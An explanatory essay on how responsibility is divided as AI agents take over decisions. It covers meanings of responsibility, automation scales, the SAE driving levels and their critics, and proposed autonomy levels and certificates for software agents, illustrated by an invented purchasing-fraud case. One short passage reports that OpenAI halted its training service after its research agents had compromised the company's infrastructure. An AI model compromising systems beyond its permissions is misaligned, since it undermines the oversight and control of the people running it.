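# Who answers when AI acts: how responsibility is divided as AI moves from tool to semi-autonomous collaborator

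## What changes when software decides and acts

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. With older office software, a person chooses each operation. An agent works out the steps and carries them out, so it makes some decisions that an employee or a customer used to make. A handover is the transfer of a task or decision from a person to a system.

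Companies and courts still expect a person or a firm to answer for the result when software acts. They usually expect this because someone chose the act and knew what she was doing, but that reasoning fits less well when she chose only the goal. Engineers have worried since the 1970s about whether the person in charge still has as much control as her role requires, first with remotely operated undersea vehicles, later with cars, and now with software that writes code, runs experiments and spends money.

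An invented case helps distinguish the parties. A small company that sells candles online buys a purchasing agent from a software firm. The company connects the agent to its bank account and lets it choose suppliers, place orders of up to $5,000 and pay for them without approval. An employee must approve larger orders. When an employee asks the agent to order shipping boxes, it compares offers, chooses a supplier the company has never dealt with, orders $4,800 worth of boxes and pays. The supplier is a fraud. No boxes arrive, and nobody can trace the fraudster or the money.

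The software firm is the developer, which builds the system. The candle company is the deployer, which puts the system to work, and the employee is the user, who gives it a task. One party can fill all three roles. Two outsiders also lose something, a customer whose candles ship late because there is no box for them and an honest box maker who would otherwise have got the order. The fraudster is clearly to blame, but it is much less clear who else is responsible, and for what.

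### Five meanings of "responsible"

People at the candle company could agree on every fact and still give different answers to "who was responsible?", because the word has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to separate causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. It treats accountability as part of moral responsibility. Companies and public bodies also use "accountability" in a wider, more everyday sense, so it deserves its own row.

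| Sense | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being a cause of what happened, though perhaps not the main one | A clerk's typing error causes a double payment. |
| Role responsibility | The tasks and duties that come with a position | A purchasing manager has to check new suppliers. |
| Accountability | The obligation to explain and justify what happened to someone who can impose consequences | The manager has to explain a loss to the owner, who can dismiss her. |
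| Moral responsibility | Being the author of an outcome through a free and informed choice | A clerk knowingly pays a fake invoice for a friend. |
| Liability | A legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it | A shop has to refund a customer for goods it never sent. |

Causation is the easiest of these to establish, but it settles the least about who should answer for the outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The employee's request, the $5,000 limit, the link to the bank account, the agent's ranking of suppliers and the fake listing all pass this test. In Porter and colleagues' account, causing an outcome is necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but not sufficient for either.

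Moral responsibility adds a control condition, that the person could in practice have chosen not to cause the outcome, and a knowledge condition, that she could reasonably have foreseen it. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the ordinary standard of care for others. Porter and colleagues call this last step accountability. The employee who wanted boxes certainly started the process, but she never saw the supplier's name, and how far she could have foreseen a fraud depends on what the company had told her about the agent.

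Legal liability depends less on control. In negligence, the branch of law that Porter and colleagues model most closely, a claimant has to show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm lay within the scope of the duty. They also mention, but do not model, strict liability for defective products and vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed. Under either, a firm can owe money for something that its managers neither chose nor knew about. Someone can therefore be liable without being blameworthy, and an argument that settles one question may not help with the other.

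Role responsibility is forward-looking. It covers what a person is supposed to do, and the handover disrupts it first. Porter and colleagues propose four criteria for assigning it properly. The duty should be clearly stated, suit the context, be something the person can perform with the abilities and support she has, and not clash with her other duties. Suppose the candle company had written into the employee's job description that she checks every supplier the agent uses. If the agent pays seconds after choosing a supplier, she cannot perform that duty. The job description would make it easy to blame her afterwards, but by the third criterion the fault lies in the assignment.

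Porter and colleagues treat an AI agent as having tasks but no duties, because they take it as given that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents. The first claim reflects current law. For the second, they cite the prevailing view among philosophers and add their own reason, that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. Readers who think AI systems can be moral agents will want more argument than they supply. If AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, it is a mistake, and sometimes a convenient one, to speak of transferring a duty to software. A company that declares its agent "responsible for vetting suppliers" has described a task without assigning the duty to anyone in particular.

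### Tool or collaborator

Many of these disputes rest on two different views of what the software is. If it is a tool, the person chooses each action and the software performs it, so the person responsible is also roughly the one with control and knowledge. A collaborator, by contrast, chooses the steps toward a goal the person sets.

*From Prompts to Context* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) turns the contrast into three levels, based on how fully the human specifies the task, how much initiative the AI takes in carrying it out, and how far the AI shapes the decisions involved.

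- As a tool, the AI does bounded jobs under tight instructions, such as completing a line of code. People control both the objective and the limits of the task.
- As a partner, it proposes options and points out trade-offs. People still frame the objective and decide what to accept.
- As an autonomous agent, it receives a high-level goal, then plans and executes many steps. People keep oversight, validation and the handling of ethical and organisational consequences.

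A purchasing system at the partner level would have shown the employee three box makers and let her pick. The candle company bought a system of the third kind. Lê and colleagues include a role for humans in their definition of that level, but they did not test it. Their case study followed a software team building a feature for learners' competency profiles and examined how to record who and what contributed to the work. It did not address whether a person can validate an autonomous agent's actions at the speed the agent works.

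Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, write that agents are tools that follow the developer's prompt, and that the notion of AI autonomy is "a dead end". They still find "collaboration" a useful way to look at the same software, because ceding autonomy sounds like a change along one dimension, whereas developers divide work with an agent along many. They concede that agents' behavior is hard to predict. They argue that what matters in practice is whether the agent interprets the prompt as the developer meant it and whether the developer understands what the resulting code will do.

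In August and September 2026 they surveyed developers on whether the human or the agent should do each of 19 kinds of task, and kept 242 sets of answers. Among the 171 respondents who used coding agents at least monthly, 86% gave the final judgement that a change is ready to ship wholly or mainly to the human, and 84% gave throwaway prototypes wholly or mainly to the agent. Users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for the agent's mistakes. Users were divided on who should review a change for gaps, risks and problems, with 36% leaning to the human, 36% to the agent, and the rest saying about equally. Many of these developers, then, want to keep the final approval but share the checking it depends on. One respondent feared ending up where "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

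The percentages describe only these respondents. Ververs and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and close to two thirds of those who named a country worked in Germany. Ververs and colleagues also asked who should do a task, which is not always who does it.

Much of the disagreement over terms disappears if autonomy means the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense is different from capability. A crude script that pays invoices overnight has more autonomy than a brilliant model that only answers questions. A system can be a tool, in the sense that it has no duties, and still make choices that no person reviews. Calling the purchasing agent a tool means the candle company cannot blame the software, but it doesn't ensure that the employee sees the supplier's name before the payment goes out.

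### Two ancestors of today's scales

Engineers needed finer categories than "tool" and "collaborator" long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator at the surface could steer every movement, or could hand some of the work to a computer, watch, and step in when necessary. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation ranks such arrangements from full human control to none.

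*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two ends of the autonomy scale. At level 1, the human makes and implements every decision. At level 10, the computer acts fully autonomously and informs the human only if it decides to. The middle of the scale matters more for everyday software. At level 5, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time, and at level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards. A supervisor who is distracted and doesn't respond therefore blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

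The purchasing agent's level depends on the size of the payment. Above $5,000 it works at level 5. Below that it works at level 7 if it reports each payment, and higher if it reports only on request. The $4,800 order therefore needed no one's approval, and a fraudster who guesses such a limit has good reason to ask for slightly less.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For the candle company, the four functions are collecting offers, ranking them, choosing a supplier, and ordering and paying. The company could let the agent collect and rank offers while a person chooses the supplier,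 or have a person choose and the agent pay.

The split also reveals a weakness in the obvious remedy of making the employee approve every payment. Approval would formally restore her control over the decision, but she would still rely on information the agent had gathered and ranked, and a fake supplier with a good website could look like the best offer. She might have no time to redo the agent's work.

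Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Well before they wrote, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in an American review of human-factors research, described a growing class of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Later scales, including the driving levels and the newer ones for software agents, adapt these two ideas to their own fields. Hasan and colleagues add that an actor may have authority not only to carry out a task but also to break it into parts, start new tasks unprompted, or change who works with whom. The undersea setting gave less reason to single out these powers. They also tie autonomy to the situation, so an agent can have wide authority in one task and hardly any in the next. This is a proposal, which they illustrate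 with a single software tool. Still, it identifies a choice the candle company may never have considered, which is whether the agent may order boxes only when someone asks or whenever it calculates that stocks are low. In the second case, there might be no user who requested a bad order.

### How far the handover has gone

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it now had an automated "research intern", a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the post, people still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This closely matches the collaborator arrangement, in which people set the goals and make the final decisions while the system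 carries out many of the steps in between.

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours for each eight-hour day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time doesn't measure output either, but it does limit supervision, because a researcher with that much agent activity under her name can inspect results and samples but cannot follow every step.

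During the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks equivalent to four to eight hours of human work, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. The company that reported these figures was measuring its own product. It used an AI classifier to judge success, excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and calls its measurements preliminary. With those limits, the figures fit the claim that people still direct the work, at least in the sense that they choose its aims and often correct its course.

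OpenAI's staff have also used their power to stop training. On 20 July, they temporarily shut down the service on which training ran, after discovering that agents had already compromised the company's research infrastructure. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release.

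## What the SAE driving levels assign, and what they leave open

OpenAI designed its division of labour for its own staff. Carmakers have shared a vocabulary for such divisions since 2014, when SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, issued a standard known as J3016. The terms "Level 2" and "Level 4" come from its scale. SAE prepared the latest edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft successor to the ISO version. Work on the draft began in August 2023.

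SAE took most of its levels from a German scale and added a top level for a car that can drive anywhere. Like Parasuraman and colleagues, it splits the work into parts, and it records who is supposed to do each.

### The parts of driving

SAE divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort means handling the car in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding to overtake. Operational effort means making the split-second corrections that keep the car in its lane or clear of a sudden obstacle. The *dynamic driving task* covers tactical and operational effort, which together make up all the real-time work of operating the car on the road. A passenger in a driverless taxi decides where to go and hands over the entire dynamic driving task.

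*Object and event detection and response* is the part of that task most people would call watching the road and reacting to it. It includes noticing a cyclist, recognising her as one, preparing to respond, and responding.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the maker designed a feature for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

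*Fallback* is the response required when the system fails or leaves its domain. A person who handles the fallback either drives on manually or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. A system that handles it must reach such a stop by itself. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system that can drive in a traffic jam may be unable to get off the road when its radar fails.

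### Five questions and six levels

Five questions fix the level of a feature:

1. Does it perform either the steering or the speed control on a sustained basis? If not, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it perform both at once? If it performs only one, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to everything that matters there? If not, it is at Level 2.
4. Does it also handle the fallback? If it sometimes needs a person for that, it is at Level 3.
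5. Does it work only within a limited domain? If so, it is at Level 4. If not, it is at Level 5.

Automatic emergency braking is not "sustained" because it acts only for a moment, and conventional cruise control holds a speed without reacting to traffic, so a car with only these features is at Level 0. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, counts as Level 1.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who handles the fallback | Where the feature works |
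|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited domain |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited domain |
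| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive |

Up to Level 2, the person behind the wheel is the driver. At Level 3, SAE calls that person a "fallback-ready user", and at Levels 4 and 5 everyone in the car is a passenger.

### Who watches, and who steps in

The role of the person in the driver's seat changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature steers, accelerates and brakes, but it cannot recognise some events on the road, so the driver must watch both the road and the feature. She decides whether conditions suit the feature, and she must take over at once when something goes wrong, whether or not the car warns her.

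Even a hands-free feature can be Level 2. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, gives the example of General Motors' Super Cruise. Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when it has a problem, so it uses a camera to monitor the driver's face and switches off if the driver stops paying attention.

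At Level 3 the system monitors the road. The user need not supervise it and may turn to something else, but she must stay "receptive". SAE International illustrates receptivity with a fire alarm, which a person can notice without monitoring it. When the system detects a fault in itself or nears the edge of its domain, it issues a request to intervene, then keeps driving for at least several seconds while she takes over. Wendling adds that the car must manage every time-critical situation itself before it hands over, since it makes no sense to hand control to someone in the middle of an emergency. Experiments on takeover times can test whether a few seconds are enough.

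The Level 3 user must also respond to "evident" vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre or a broken suspension part, even if the system issues no request to intervene. SAE assumes that she will feel the car pull to one side.

Between Levels 3 and 4, responsibility for the fallback moves from the person to the system. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself where there is a clear shoulder, but on a bridge without one it may need the person to take over. If she doesn't respond, some cars will stop in their lane. SAE does not count that as fallback, so the feature stays at Level 3. A Level 4 feature must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without her. For example, if she sleeps past the end of the freeway and doesn't respond to the car's alert, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

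At Level 4, the user has less responsibility and also less power to take back the wheel. A Level 3 system must disengage as soon as the user asks, because she may have noticed a failure that the system did not detect. A Level 4 system may delay disengaging, for example until the car has left a tight curve or a convoy in which the gaps are too short for a human driver.

A driverless car can be at Level 3 or Level 4 depending on how a remote worker helps it. In Wendling's example, a double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the only way round is across a double yellow line. The car is at Level 3 if a worker in an operations centre steers it past with a joystick, and at Level 4 if the worker sends instructions and the car performs the manoeuvre, though the two would look the same to a pedestrian.

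### One trip at four levels

SAE assigns a level to each feature, so one car can have features at several levels. It gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control (Level 1), highway assistance (Level 2), a feature for freeway traffic jams (Level 3) and automated valet parking (Level 4). Suppose a commuter called Nadia owns such a car.

Nadia drives through her suburb at Level 0, with the automation switched off. On the freeway she turns on highway assistance. The car now steers and keeps its distance, but she is still the driver and has to watch the road. When traffic thickens, she engages the traffic-jam feature and becomes the fallback-ready user, free to answer her messages. Twenty minutes later the car reaches a crash where police are sending traffic off the freeway, and it prompts her to intervene. She takes the wheel and is the driver again. Downtown, she gets out at a parking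 garage and sends the car to find a space. SAE would now call her a dispatcher rather than a passenger, because she isn't in the car.

Her duties changed most when she moved from highway assistance to the traffic-jam feature, even though the car steered and braked in both stages while she sat behind the wheel. If she is wrong about which feature is on, she may read her messages while neither she nor the car is fully watching the road. Calling it "a Level 3 car" is therefore risky, because that description is correct only while the traffic-jam feature is on.

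### A role that the maker assigns

SAE International calls its levels "technical rather than legal" and nominal rather than ordinal, so the numbers work as names. Level 4 is not better than Level 2, or necessarily more advanced. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. SAE also rejects fractional levels such as "Level 2.5" because they would blur who is supposed to do what.

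The maker assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a level, and the level doesn't change when the car or the person performs poorly. For example, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the fallback-ready user. A prototype Level 4 feature is still Level 4 even when a test driver has to supervise it and step in.

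This rule makes sense because if the level dropped whenever someone neglected her task, nobody could say beforehand whose task it was. But the rule also makes the level a poor guide to what is happening on a particular road. The test driver in the prototype watches and intervenes much as a Level 2 driver does, yet the prototype is classed as Level 4 because that is the product the company hopes to sell.

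An SAE level states the role a person is expected to play, but it isn't evidence that she can play it. SAE has no counterpart to Porter and colleagues' third criterion, that the person must be able to perform the duty. A carmaker can give a driver the job of watching a nearly faultless machine for three hours, whether or not she can do it. The assignment is still clear, and SAE mainly set out to clarify who should be watching.

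The levels also do not settle who is liable when the person fails. SAE warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have legal meanings that differ from its technical ones, and it leaves those meanings to statutes and courts. It also discourages saying that a driver "has control", because engineers, lawyers and the public use the word differently. This precaution is sensible in a technical vocabulary, but it means the levels cannot be used to judge whether the person held responsible had enough control to deserve it.

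### Do the levels cause the problem?

Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, think the levels themselves are at fault. Their paper in *Communications of the ACM*, *Unsafe At Any Level*, opens with Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla said Huang knew its Autopilot feature was imperfect, and that the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention.

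Canellas and Haga's argument concerns Level 2, the level of Autopilot, where the driver performs "the remainder" of the dynamic driving task. They call this leftover allocation, because designers automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to the human. Nothing guarantees that a person can do the job that is left. It consists mainly of monitoring, and they write that engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep this up for long. The driver must also judge when to switch the feature off, although she cannot see much of what it is doing. They conclude that crashes like Huang's were foreseeable and that makers cannot blame the driver alone.

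They compare the driver to a member of a two-person team whose teammate has all the instructions. She may have to finish the assignment at any moment, without notice, and if the team fails it will be entirely her fault. They want regulators to ask how the driver and the automation can work together, whereas the levels specify only who does what. They also cite Sheridan, the co-author of the 1978 scale, who wrote forty years later that he never intended levels of automation as a prescription for design.

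How well people monitor automation is a question for the experimental literature, but if Canellas and Haga are right about it, Level 2 is a badly designed job. It is harder to show that J3016 is to blame. Canellas and Haga complain that the levels describe only the automation. That is true of the level names, but the full text lists the user's duties at every level. (They quote the 2018 edition, but the Level 2 duties are much the same in the 2021 edition.) SAE does not explain how a person could manage those duties. It notes that monitoring the user is mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, but does not require it.

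SAE also does not tell anyone to automate as much as possible. Super Cruise and Autopilot were both at Level 2 in 2021, but their makers checked on the driver differently. Super Cruise used a face camera, while Autopilot had long relied on sensing hands on the steering wheel, which owners could defeat by hanging a weight on the wheel. Tesla did not announce until that May that it would begin using a cabin camera as well. The scale allowed both the better design and the worse one. Canellas and Haga offer no evidence that Tesla would have built Autopilot differently if the levels had never existed.

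### Koopman's proposal for advanced Level 2

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University blames SAE less. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) acknowledges that J3016 is not a safety standard and is not presented as one. But Koopman argues that a car that meets only the minimum requirements for Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be safe. At Level 2, the maker would have to add driver monitoring that keeps people attentive, and he thinks there is not yet enough evidence to show which methods do.

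At Level 3, his main worry is the "evident" failure. Koopman has seen people drive along with smoke pouring from the engine or a tyre completely flat, apparently unaware of it, and they were supposed to be paying attention. Someone absorbed in a film will hardly do better. He sees three ways out:

- The maker could monitor the user closely enough that she can respond to a failure. This is harder than at Level 2, because she has even less to do.
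- The maker could restrict the feature to conditions in which stopping in the lane is acceptably safe, such as slow traffic jams, and have the car detect every relevant failure and stop.
- The maker could build a Level 4 system.

None of these would require SAE to change a word, since its levels set minimum capabilities and a maker is free to exceed them.

Companies call their more capable Level 2 features "Level 2+", a term that SAE rejects. Koopman's later *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) would define it as a feature that meets the Level 2 requirements and can also change roads at an intersection or interchange. His leading example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving. He wants the law to treat such features like Level 3. He argues that the better the car drives, the less anyone can expect an ordinary person to watch it for hours and then react instantly. He says the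 car should manage the driver and keep everyone safe for the ten or thirty seconds, or longer, that she needs to get back into the task.

Koopman also suspects that the current boundary encourages abuse. In a November 2022 post, he wrote that American rules and proposals dealt with Levels 3 to 5, so a company could call a prototype of a more automated system Level 2, let ordinary owners use it, and tell them they were responsible for safety. A charge of mislabeling is hard to prove or disprove because, under the design-intent rule, the maker chooses the level, and SAE itself says no test can conclusively verify it.

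Wendling had already dismissed the idea of a level between 2 and 3. "There are no in-betweens!" she said. Either the person has to watch the road or she doesn't. Wendling is right under J3016, where a driver who supervises a left turn across traffic has the same role as one who supervises lane-keeping on an empty freeway. Koopman draws his line based on how hard the supervising is rather than who does it. A legislature regulating safety has good reason to consider that difficulty, and it can write its own definition without SAE's permission.

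### Describing and regulating

SAE answers both criticisms by saying that it wrote J3016 to describe features, not to regulate them. Use of the document is voluntary, and SAE says that it imposes no requirements and that nobody should call a feature unsafe merely because it doesn't meet a level's definition. Wendling called it a convention that could have been different, and an engineering standard not really aimed at the general public.

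This is a convincing answer to the charge that SAE endorsed unsafe designs, but a less convincing one to the charge that the levels shape what regulators do. SAE lists answering questions of scope in "developing laws, policies, regulations, and standards" among the document's purposes, and it meant the text to be useful in law, the media and public discourse. Canellas and Haga point out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, adopted the levels as its own categories. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, carmakers and policymakers use the scale and found that it also spreads through the media.

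If a law imposes duties from Level 3 upward, the maker's description of its own product helps decide whether those duties apply. SAE did not impose this, though it hoped lawmakers would use the levels to set a rule's scope. The fault lies mostly with laws that rely on the label alone. Lawmakers could keep using the levels to define which features a rule covers and add what SAE leaves out, such as proof that drivers stay attentive or limits on where a feature will switch on.

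In 2022 Koopman wrote that no government should put the SAE levels into its safety regulations. By 2024 he was working within them, because pending bills already used them and he thought moving Level 2+ into the Level 3 group was the quickest available improvement. The case for changing the rules is stronger than the case for the particular boundary he proposes. Some of the deaths he cites occurred when cars using plain Level 2 features drove under trucks crossing the road, and those crashes would support stricter rules for all of Level 2. He defends the intersection test mainly as simple and hard to dispute. In his alternative scheme of 2021, which names each mode of operation after what the driver has to do, he set the boundary low enough to include ordinary highway features such as Autopilot and Super Cruise.

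## Levels of autonomy for software agents

Like Koopman's alternative scheme for cars, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines levels by the user's role. Its five levels are named operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, and the user does less at each higher level.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
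| 1, operator | User | User, with help from the agent on request | She starts or approves each of the agent's actions |
| 2, collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | She can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| 3, consultant | Agent, after hearing the user's comments | Agent | She gives advice, asks for changes or pauses the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4, approver | Agent | Agent | She approves or rejects important actions and helps when the agent gets stuck |
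| 5, observer | Agent | Agent | She can read a log and press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4, based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. Their examples for Level 5 were research systems such as The AI Scientist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting the agents a company builds itself by risk, later adopted the scale and calls for stricter governance as the level rises.

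### One order at five levels

Feng and colleagues describe roles and controls but not who should take the blame at each level. Porter and colleagues' third criterion, that a person must be able to perform any duty assigned to her, can be used to decide this. For the candle company's $4,800 order, the answer is different at each level.

As an operator, the employee runs the purchase herself. She looks for box makers while the agent suggests search terms, summarises sellers' websites and fills in an order form, which she submits. She picked the fraudulent supplier, so the company can fairly ask her why she trusted it. It would be less fair to blame her for an error in the agent's summary, such as an invented trading history, if she had no practical way to spot it.

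As a collaborator, she edits a plan the agent drafted, and the two divide the steps. Suppose she chooses to check new suppliers herself and has the agent compare prices. They work in a shared document, and she can take over the agent's part at any time. She answers for the supplier checks because she kept that step, and for any obvious problems in the shared document. If she had delegated the checks too, the company could ask why, and whether she looked at the result.

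As a consultant, she gives advice and the agent does the buying. It shows her a plan, then asks whether she cares more about price or delivery time. She can tell it to redo a step, but she may not be able to do it herself. She answers for the advice she gave. If the agent asked whether to try an unknown supplier and she said yes without thinking, she has to explain that advice, but she doesn't answer for the choice of supplier if the agent asked her only about box sizes.

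The candle company's actual arrangement comes closest to Level 4. The agent plans and buys by itself, and interrupts someone only when it gets stuck or an action meets a condition for approval. In Feng and colleagues' version, the user can set these conditions before the agent starts. At the candle company, the managers set one, a $5,000 limit, and this order fell below it. The employee approved nothing, so she answers at most for asking for boxes. The managers have more to explain, because requiring approval for the first order from any new supplier would at least have brought this one to a person's attention.

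As an observer, the employee could read about the payment in the log and switch the agent off, which would prevent another bad order but not recover the $4,800. The company could blame her for ignoring the log only if reading it was her job and she had time to do it. The people who connected a bank account to a system that a user can only switch off would have to do most of the explaining. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a case for it where the material is so complex that human involvement would add errors, or where a closed test environment keeps the agent from affecting the outside world, but ordering cardboard boxes meets neither condition.

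The employee's share shrinks at each level, and the share of whoever set up the system grows. Feng and colleagues' scale covers only the employee's side of this change. It assigns roles to the user and design choices to the developer, but has no separate category for a deployer such as the candle company, which chose the limit here.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They imagine an agent with the same model, tools and computer receiving the same request at different levels of autonomy, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At Level 1 the agent suggests searches while the user does the research, and at Level 5 it writes the whole report alone.

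They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention (loosely, whatever prompts an action) and carry it out. An agent's tools limit its agency. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes calculations all day unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

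The distinction gives the candle company two remedies. It could reduce the agent's autonomy by making it ask before paying anyone new. Or it could reduce the agent's agency by letting it pay only suppliers on an approved list, which would have blocked the fraudulent payment even if no employee was available to review it.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) take a similar view of capability in *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for classifying progress towards artificial general intelligence. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, greater capability makes new arrangements between people and AI possible, up to full autonomy, but the choice of arrangement also depends on the context, including safety.

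*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines its own levels of autonomy, which rise as the user provides less input and the developer writes less of the code, and finds that the risks rise too. Its case against full autonomy is stronger if autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can then improve the model and still keep the controls. If full autonomy came automatically with capability, preventing it would mean halting progress on capability. Even so, the developer may not want to keep the controls, because an agent that stops to ask is slower, and the pauses are likely to look more wasteful as its work gets better.

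### Certificates for autonomy

Under the driving standard, the maker declares the level of its own product. Feng and colleagues want an outside body to check an agent's level. They propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI evaluation nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

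The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. If the candle company's software firm gave the agent a new tool, such as one for borrowing money, the firm would have to renew the certificate. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate to learn how an agent is supposed to behave before connecting to it.

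For the tests, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", which works as follows:

1. The testers choose a set of tasks and a threshold for success.
2. They run the agent with no help. If it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it is at Level 5.
3. If it falls short, a standby user adds the kind of help that belongs to Level 4, such as approvals and rejections.
4. If it still falls short, the user adds the advice of Level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds.
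5. The help that was finally enough determines the level.

This procedure fits poorly with the idea behind it, because the least help an agent needs to succeed largely measures its capability, which Feng and colleagues have just separated from autonomy. A bad purchasing agent might find honest suppliers only when an employee advises it. The test would put it at Level 3, even if nothing in its design makes it wait for advice before paying. A certificate would then lead the user to expect a consultation that might never happen. To certify an upper limit, testers would have to find out what the agent does without help, particularly whether it stops.

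Even a sound certificate would be a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues compare two agents that can earn money, one at Level 5 that does so alone and one at Level 4 that needs a single approval from its user. If the user will readily give that approval, the risks are much the same. Feng and colleagues propose the certificates but report no trial of them.

### What the other scales measure

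Four other papers present numbered scales, each for a different purpose. Morris and colleagues classify the role the AI plays when working with a person. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the vehicle levels to artificial teammates in general, including robots. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also adapts the vehicle levels, to measure how far a system acts without direction from its "principal", the person or people it acts for. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Human Agency Scale, which starts from the task and rates how much human involvement it needs.

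| Scale | What it measures | Lowest level | Level 3 | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 0 to 5 | The AI's role | No AI | Collaborator, on equal terms with the human | Fully autonomous agent |
| Mirsky, L0 to L5 | The agent's power to decide independently of a human teammate | Fixed routine | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back | Full autonomy in all conditions |
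| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.0 to A.5 | Freedom from the principal's direction | Acts only as the principal dictates | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Does all tasks without oversight |
| Shao, Zope and colleagues, H1 to H5 | Human involvement that a task needs | AI does the task alone | Equal partnership | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Level numbers are not interchangeable between scales. "Consultant" is Level 2 for Morris and colleagues, where the AI gives advice when a person asks for it, and Level 3 for Feng and colleagues, where the person gives the advice. Higher levels on the Human Agency Scale mean more human involvement, the reverse of the other scales. A company rule against "anything above Level 3" would limit the AI's autonomy under most of these scales, but under the Human Agency Scale it would rule out the tasks that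 depend most on people.

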